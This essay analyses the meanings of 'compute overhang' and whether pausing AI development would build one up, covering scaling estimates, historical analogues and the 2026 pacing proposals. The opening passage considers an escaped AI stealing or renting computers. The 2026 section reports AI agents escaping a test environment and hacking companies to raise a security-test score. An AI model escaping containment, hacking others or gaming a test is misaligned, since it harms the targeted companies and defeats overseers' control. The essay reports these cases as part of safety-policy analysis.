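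He also considers what happens if people are cautious and allow human-level AI only a tiny part of the world's computing power. A single escaped system could then steal or rent machines, as in Yudkowsky's 2008 scenario, with few other AIs competing for them. He borrows Shulman's description of such a world as "dry tinder everywhere, waiting for sparks".

How much the copies could achieve together is less certain than how many there would be. devrandom argues that they should cooperate better than people do because they are identical. Developers can train one copy further and send the change to all the others, while human colleagues have to teach each other slowly. Readers of the post replied that identical copies would also share blind spots, and that teams of GPT-4 instances had so far gained only a little over a single one. Sharing improvements this way seems to be an advantage over human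 teams, but the evidence from 2024 came from models far below human level and is a poor guide to what better ones could do.

### Room to scale

*Taboo "compute overhang"* reports the different definitions of "hardware overhang" that some of the writer's friends gave when asked. The most common was that enough hardware for human-level AI already exists. The post dismisses this concept as not useful. In the comments, the writer explains that with arbitrarily good methods people could train human-level AI on very little hardware, so a claim about hardware is meaningful only relative to a particular level of algorithmic progress.

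One reader answered that the chance of finding a much more efficient method is what matters, because the world might be one or a few easy insights away from building AGI on a much smaller budget than the largest training runs so far. That is close to the original worry, and it requires a judgement about undiscovered algorithms, which is hard to make but not meaningless. Another reader admitted using the term for several other things, including the chance that "a couple hackers in a garage" will make the breakthrough and how quickly developers will reduce the computing needed after one.

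For a single definition, the post suggests basing the size of a compute overhang on how much developers could enlarge the biggest training runs at short notice. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* uses a similar definition, based on how much leading developers could quickly improve their systems if they wanted to and were allowed to. It measures the overhang in orders of magnitude of training compute, so a developer that could train with 100 times as much compute as it does now has an overhang of two orders of magnitude.

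One advantage of this version is that outsiders can estimate it. Epoch AI puts OpenAI's computing at the end of 2025 at about 1.74 million H100-equivalents, with a 90% interval from 1.25 to 2.19 million. If all of those chips trained one model for 100 days at a quarter of their peak speed, they would perform about 3.7 × 10^27 FLOP, about seven times as much as a run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP. OpenAI would have to stop all its experiments and cut off around a billion users to do this. If it used only the half of its computing that goes to research, the run would be less than four times as large. Both multiples are probably too high, because the chips are in many places and a single training run needs them to exchange data constantly.

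Renting other people's chips would add more room. Epoch AI estimates that the five AI developers with the most computing power probably used less than half of the world's total at the end of 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic together had 15% to 20% of the chips in operation. If they quadruple their computing each year while the world total triples, their share will double in two and a half years and reach about 80% in five. After that, their computing could grow only as fast as the industry makes chips. For the two companies to keep quadrupling their computing, the industry would have to more than double its capital spending every year, even allowing for better chips. Epoch AI thinks this is feasible only if AI starts to accelerate economic growth dramatically.

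### How the meanings differ

| Meaning | What is in surplus | What must be true | What would use it up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original hardware overhang | Computers able to run many copies of the first working design | Algorithms come last, some time after the hardware is sufficient, and the first design is economical | Useful weaker systems that already occupy the hardware, or a wasteful first design |
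| Spending gap | Money that companies could put into larger models | Existing methods improve with scale, and companies haven't yet paid for the scale they could afford | Larger AI budgets |
| Copy surplus | The machines that trained the model | Training uses computation far faster than one finished copy does | Models that think at great length, or the next training run on the same machines |
| Scaling room | Chips that developers could quickly move to a larger training run | The largest runs use a small share of the chips that developers can get and connect | Larger training runs, or customers who outbid the developers |

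The same purchase can shrink one kind of overhang and enlarge another. When a company spends $10 billion on chips to train a bigger model, it narrows the spending gap. If it trains that model on more text in the same number of days, it also increases the copy surplus. The purchase also raises the potential for an overhang in the original sense, because more hardware would be available if someone discovered a more efficient algorithm the following year. A claim that investment is "using up the overhang" may therefore be true of the spending gap but false of the copy surplus and the original kind of overhang.

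The spending gap can also be large when scaling room is small, and vice versa. In 2020 the big technology companies had plenty of money for larger models, but buying the chips to train them would have strained Nvidia's supply. In 2026 the chips exist, and a developer with enough influence over their owners could make its training runs several times larger without anyone building another data centre, but the industry has little profit left to spend.

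The term "algorithmic overhang" seems to describe the opposite of a hardware overhang but sometimes means the same thing. *We are in an Algorithmic Overhang*, a LessWrong post, predicts that neural networks like GPT will never match the human brain in every field, at any size, because they learn too little from their data. According to the post, the brain uses a very different learning algorithm, which researchers could describe in a handful of scientific papers.

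This is the purest form of the original overhang, in which powerful hardware exists before the simple idea needed to use it. A reader pointed out that Byrnes had called the same situation a "hardware overhang", and suggested the clumsier but clearer "hardware-ahead-of-algorithms overhang". The writer accepted the description. Read literally, "algorithmic overhang" should mean that good algorithms exist before the computers needed to run them, which is the hardware-limited case.

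## Does pausing AI development build up a compute overhang?

In 2023 people began asking AI companies to stop training larger models, and opponents answered with an overhang argument. They argue that if governments ban the largest training runs for a few years while chips keep improving and companies keep buying them, developers will be able to start a run far larger than their last one when the ban ends. AI would then advance as much in months as it otherwise would have in years. They conclude that a pause replaces gradual progress with sudden progress, which is more dangerous.

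This is an overhang in the sense of scaling room. It doesn't require a missing idea, because developers know what to do next but the law forbids it.

### OpenAI's statement and the 2023 letter

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, used a version of the argument in a 2023 statement, reproduced in the LessWrong post *Sam Altman planning for AGI and beyond*. He wrote that many people at the company thought the safest course was for AGI to arrive soon and then take off slowly. They expected a short wait to make coordination easier and a slow takeoff more likely "due to less of a compute overhang".

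Readers of the post disagreed about what this meant. One objected that if AGI came soon, developers wouldn't yet have spent all they could on computing, so the overhang would be large. Another took Altman to mean that if everybody stopped working on AGI for ten years, computers would improve so much that AGI might then run on a small cluster or even a laptop. The first reader accepted this, but distinguished ten years of steady work from ten years of no work followed by a quick success. With steady work, developers use better chips as they appear, so room to scale has less chance to build up.

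The same statement, OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond*, also says that the most advanced projects may at some point need to agree to limit how fast the compute used for new models grows, and that coordination to slow down at critical moments will probably be important. Such a limit would itself create room to scale up if the supply of chips grew faster than the limit allowed.

Also in 2023, an open letter asked AI companies to pause giant experiments for six months. Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought*, which describes a debate among people who all thought AI was dangerous, explains the overhang objection to the letter. A pause might slow algorithmic progress very slightly, because researchers would have fewer big models to test ideas on, but it wouldn't slow hardware progress at all. When the pause ended, companies would rush to use six months of hardware improvements, and AI would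 advance in "one giant jump". Gradual progress seems safer because developers can find and fix problems in simpler systems first.

Cheaper chips alone can't produce a giant jump after a six-month pause. At the two rates of price-performance growth used earlier, the same money would buy a run 15% to 22% larger. The largest runs have been growing about fivefold a year, so that is four to six weeks of normal growth. A giant jump would have to come mostly from chips that companies bought during the pause but couldn't use for a large run.

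Longer pauses raise more serious problems. Nora Belrose's *AI pause will likely backfire* (2023) argues that a pause would increase the chance of one or a handful of AIs rapidly becoming far more capable than the rest. Astral Codex Ten quotes her reasoning that countries outside the agreement would start to catch up, putting the countries inside it under pressure to lift the ban as soon as possible, which would make it hard to lift gradually. In the same debate, Matthew Barnett (not the Barnett who catalogued training improvements) argued that a pause might drag on indefinitely, and would then either collapse and release the whole overhang or need ever harsher international pressure to survive.

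### Sandberg's advice in 2010

Sandberg considered what to do about an overhang long before anyone proposed a pause. In *Why early singularities are softer*, he saw the danger as a late breakthrough in software, so he first suggested removing the software limits early. He thought this was presumably very hard, because otherwise somebody would already have done it. His alternative was to speed up brain emulation by working harder on scanning and neuroscience. If emulation came early enough, hardware would still be the limit, and what researchers learned from it might lead to early, hardware-limited AI as well.

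He also wanted institutions that could cope with an unexpected breakthrough, for example through limits on arms races and "perhaps even deliberate slowing of Moore's law". He doubted that anybody would build them, because people have little incentive to prepare for something that looks unlikely, and he asked who would want to slow Moore's law.

An overhang is a gap between the hardware that exists and the AI that uses it, so people can shrink it by speeding up AI or by slowing down hardware. OpenAI's statement favours speeding up AI. Somebody who wants a pause and accepts the overhang argument could instead support restricting chips along with training.

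### Two years without large training runs

Suppose a developer finishes its largest training run on the day a two-year pause begins, then starts another with the same budget on the day the pause ends. If price-performance doubles every 2.5 years, the new run is about 1.7 times as large. To train a much larger one, the developer needs access to more chips, which depends on how many the industry bought during the pause.

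The next table gives the size of the first run after the pause. From the third row on, it assumes the run uses the same share of the world's AI chips as the last run before the pause. The final column converts each step into months of normal growth, at fivefold a year.

| What happens during the two years | Size of the next run | Months of normal growth |
|---|---|---|
| Same budget, price-performance doubles every 2.5 years | 1.7 times | 4 |
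| Same budget, price-performance grows 49% a year | 2.2 times | 6 |
| Annual spending on chips stays flat | 4.7 times | 11 |
| The stock of AI chips grows 3.3-fold a year | 11 times | 18 |
| The stock of AI computing grows fivefold a year | 25 times | 24 |

The flat-spending row assumes that the stock of chips was growing 3.3-fold a year before the pause, that chips then improve by 49% a year and that nobody throws any away. The last row is the worst case because it uses the fivefold growth rate of the largest training runs, and the stock of chips has been growing more slowly.

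GPT-4 used about 67 times as much training compute as GPT-3. On a logarithmic scale, a 25-fold increase is about three quarters of that jump, and a 1.7-fold increase is about an eighth.

Even the 25-fold step only brings training compute back to where it would have been without a pause. Two years of progress arriving at the end of a two-year pause wouldn't be a jump on AI Impacts' measure of discontinuities, because AI would be back on its old trend. But the overhang objection is that people would have much less time with the models in between.

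One reader of *Against “argument from overhang risk”*, a reply to the objection, estimated that a billion dollars would buy 64 times as much compute after a three-year pause. He assumed that Nvidia would release three new generations of gaming cards in that time, each four times better than the last. His estimate is almost certainly too high, because improvement of 49% a year gives a factor of only 3.3 over three years. He made a better point when he said that a pause would probably just cap the largest runs, leaving people free to improve smaller models.

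If algorithm research continues at full speed, it adds more than cheaper chips do. Forethought estimates that language models become twice as efficient every six months, which implies a 16-fold gain over two years. Combined with the first row of the table, this makes the next run equivalent to one about 28 times as large. Combined with the last row, it makes the run equivalent to one about 400 times as large.

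A cap on large runs would probably slow the research, though, because researchers who can't train large models may overlook methods that work only at scale. Many improvements take little computation to find, so research would still produce some gains. The cap might also leave a backlog of ideas that look unimpressive in small models, which developers could test at scale as soon as the cap ended.

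### Would companies keep buying chips?

The rows of the table differ mostly in what happens to chip purchases, and a pause would change companies' reasons for buying chips. They would still want chips to run their existing models. But OpenAI was using about half of its computing for research in 2025, and if a ban stopped most research, those chips would need another use. Investors who expected no better models for two years would have less reason to pay for new data centres.

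Stockpiling chips for the end of the pause would also be a poor investment. If performance per dollar grows by 49% a year, a company that waits two years gets 2.2 times as much computing for its money. Companies would do best to buy at the last moment, but chip factories couldn't fill all their orders at once. A large increase in computing after a pause might therefore take a year or more, just as companies took years to close the spending gap after GPT-3.

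How much overhang a pause builds up depends on what it restricts. If governments cap only the largest training runs, experiments and products will continue, and most chip purchases probably will too. In the 2023 debate, the participants broadly agreed that a successful pause would ban models above some size, such as those with more training compute than GPT-4. Governments would enforce the ban by monitoring high-performance chips and refusing to export them to countries that didn't take part. Monitoring would show who has the chips but wouldn't reduce the number of chips. A treaty that also limited chip production would leave less hardware to use when the pause ended, although Astral Codex Ten notes that countries outside an agreement would eventually make adequate chips of their own.

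Governments could also avoid the jump by lifting the ban in stages. If, after a two-year pause, they let the largest training run grow fivefold each year, progress would resume at its old pace, two years late. Belrose objects that nobody would have the patience for this once rivals were catching up. So the disagreement is partly about politics, and better estimates of chip prices won't settle it.

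### Other technologies that stopped and restarted

If pauses build up an overhang, there should be examples in the history of other technologies. Jeffrey Heninger looked for them in AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* (2023). He defined the pattern as a clear trend, a halt with an outside cause such as a war or a law, and then unusually fast growth because the technology's main input had kept improving. He checked several hundred graphs from the 135 entries of the Performance Curve Database and the 21 case studies in AI Impacts' work on discontinuities. His short answer was that there are no such examples.

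The closest match was the land speed record. Progress stopped in 1939 as the Second World War moved industry to other work, and it didn't properly resume until 1963. Engines kept improving in the meantime, but jet engines were first reserved for military aircraft and weren't widely available to private buyers until after 1958. In 1963 a jet-powered car broke the record for the first time. Speeds then rose extremely fast for two years but didn't quite reach the old trend before progress stopped again.

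The history of optical cables looks even more like an overhang, with a pause followed by a rapid return to the trend. Heninger excluded it because the cause of the pause was internal to the technology. Most new generations of cable needed one big design change, but the fourth needed three at once. This makes it useless as a precedent for a ban, though it does resemble the original overhang argument, in which progress waits for a last missing piece. Particle accelerators also progressed in bursts, as physicists exhausted one design and moved to another.

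U.S. Prohibition is a rare example of a complete ban that the government later reversed. From 1920 to 1933, industry in general improved and other countries kept making alcohol, so American producers might have returned with much lower costs. Heninger couldn't find comparable prices from before and after, but Americans drank less after Prohibition than before, which suggests that alcohol hadn't suddenly become much cheaper.

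He offers several explanations for why overhangs are rare:

- Bans seldom end cleanly. American scientists paused all recombinant DNA experiments in 1974, replaced the ban with strict guidelines a year later, and still work under tighter rules than before 1974.
- A ban makes a technology less exciting, so investors leave, and skilled people follow more slowly and take longer to come back.
- If the banned technology is a major customer for its input, the input improves more slowly. AI is one of the main markets for graphics chips and the only market for Google's AI chips.

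Heninger concludes that AI progress would more likely resume at a similar or slower rate after a ban. He also points to nuclear power, which was getting cheaper until safety rules tightened. Supporters of nuclear power say looser rules could bring construction costs back to 1960s levels, but they don't expect all the further savings the old trend would have produced by now.

In the LessWrong discussion of *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies?*, one reader suggested a possible counterexample, the Washington Naval Treaty, which limited the building of battleships between the world wars. Aircraft improved during those years, and the American navy went from about seven fleet carriers in service at the start of the war to dozens by 1945. Heninger found signs of an overhang in the tonnage of the American navy and perhaps the Italian one, but not in the other great powers' navies.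 Some of the figures also seemed to be wrong by a factor of ten. Another commenter gave what is probably the main explanation, that the United States would have built a lot of ships in any war with Japan, even without the treaty.

The study is weaker evidence than "several hundred graphs" suggests. Few of those technologies stopped progressing for outside reasons, and Heninger doesn't say how many of those failed to catch up afterward. A reader of the AI Impacts blog also objected that many technologies may not develop an overhang because their bottleneck is research into the technology. AI may differ if its bottleneck is compute, which will keep getting cheaper during a pause.

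The land speed record supports that objection, since a fast car depends heavily on its engine and the record did jump. But makers of record-breaking cars buy almost none of the world's jet engines, so a halt in car racing didn't slow engine development. AI depends heavily on hardware, as those cars did on engines, and spending on AI also funds much of the progress in hardware. None of Heninger's cases is a technology that had both features and then went through a complete pause.

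### Is a late jump worse than no delay?

Even if a pause would create some overhang, it might not do harm. *Against “argument from overhang risk”* argues that the overhang objection depends on two claims. The first is that most progress in alignment, the work of making AI systems do what people intend, will come from studying models close to superhuman ability. The second is that AI would rebound so fast after a pause that alignment research would be further behind at the same level of AI ability than without the pause. The post leaves the first claim aside and argues that the second isn't obvious. Delay is the direct effect of a pause and the rebound is a side effect, so the burden of proof should be on whoever claims that the side effect is larger.

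To see what the second claim requires, suppose dangerous AI is three years of normal progress away and a two-year pause begins today. If progress then resumes at its old rate, dangerous AI arrives five years from now. If developers get only the 1.7-fold step from cheaper chips, and progress depends on training compute, it arrives about four months sooner. If they make up all the lost progress within six months of resuming, it arrives three and a half years from now.

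In the last case, researchers gain two years with today's models but lose 18 months with later models, because developers rush past them after the pause. The pause still helps if a year studying today's models is worth more than three quarters of a year studying later ones. If the catch-up were instant, dangerous AI would arrive on the same date as without a pause. For the pause to avoid a net loss, a year with today's models would then have to be worth at least as much as a year with later ones.

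One of the main questions in AI Impacts' discussion of what determines an overhang is whether a developer that stops and restarts returns to its old rate of growth or catches up with where it would have been.

Some people would rather wait and pause when AI is about to become dangerous, because safety researchers would have the best models to study at that point. Astral Codex Ten calls this a surgical pause. The leading developers would pause for a little less time than their lead over less careful rivals. But nobody may know when AI is about to become dangerous or how large the lead is.

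Another reply, from critics of OpenAI, is that the company's purchases don't fit its argument. *Sam Altman's chip ambitions undercut OpenAI's safety* objected to Altman's plans to raise money for chip manufacturing, since more chips would mean a larger overhang. A year or more later its writer added that OpenAI had secured up to $1.5 trillion in computing deals in 2025. A reader of the 2023 statement suspected that Altman was using the overhang argument to justify something he already wanted to do.

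OpenAI could fairly answer that chips it immediately uses for larger models don't add to scaling room, but those chips still add to the copy surplus and to the original kind of overhang. *An illustrative model of backfire risks from pausing AI research* reaches a similar result with a simple model of spending, hardware efficiency and software efficiency. In that model, if AGI is near, pausing work on software efficiency can greatly raise the maximum speed of takeoff, but so can increasing investment, because more AI researchers can run at the start.

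### The slowdowns of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a test environment and hacked into at least two companies, including the AI platform Hugging Face, to improve their score on a security test. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), Altman said the incident had forced OpenAI to pause its model training. He also said developers might have to "pace the rate of AI development" to give society time to adapt. In 2023 he had considered a shorter wait for AGI safer, partly because of the overhang.

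A week after the disclosure, employees of the leading AI companies published the statement "Pacing the Frontier". *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reported that it asked the American government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that becomes necessary. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* said that OpenAI and Anthropic had both endorsed it. Its central request, as Willison (2026) quotes it, is for an international effort to develop "technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development, and doesn't mention chips or training compute.

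Anthropic's chief executive went further in September. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposes that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that companies in democratic countries agree on limits to the rate of progress, and that governments then seek agreement with authoritarian states. Amodei says that pacing doesn't mean halting training. He also thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about alignment. He compares studying those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria, and his objection doesn't rest on the overhang.

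He thinks today's models are "an almost endless gold mine of insight", and that studying them for an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. If he is right, a slowdown could be worthwhile even if developers quickly made up some of the lost progress afterwards.

The second part of Amodei's essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, followed on 30 November. Diario TI's Spanish-language report *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* says he prefers capability thresholds to caps on computing power. Regulators would block a model above a threshold unless its safety had improved to match, but the essay doesn't propose specific thresholds. He also wants a law barring much more capable new models from helping develop their successors for the first 60 to 90 days, except in safety work. Anthropic has delayed the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks, from November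 to January.

A six-week delay would build up little overhang. In six weeks, chips improving at 49% a year give about 5% more computing for the same money, and even the largest training runs, which grow fivefold a year, would grow only about 20%. Chips wouldn't sit idle during the delay, because the previous model could keep doing research on them. The gain when the delay ended would therefore be the difference between the two models.

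Critics think these steps are much too small. Anthropic's waiting period, which it calls an experiment, is 14 days. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares this to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon slowing from 90 km/h to 85. He assumes, as an optimistic case, that six more generations of Anthropic's models follow once AI starts to improve itself without human help. Six 14-day waits would then add only 84 days.

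Capability thresholds could create a larger overhang than these short delays. A company that had to stop at a threshold for two years could keep buying chips, then train a much larger model once regulators approved its safety work. The longer the wait, the more it would also gain by breaking the rules, since the chips would already be in its data centres. Amodei's plan restricts hardware only for China. He supports limits on the export of advanced chips and on China's remote access to data centres, and according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he wants to keep a slowdown from letting China overtake the United States and its allies.
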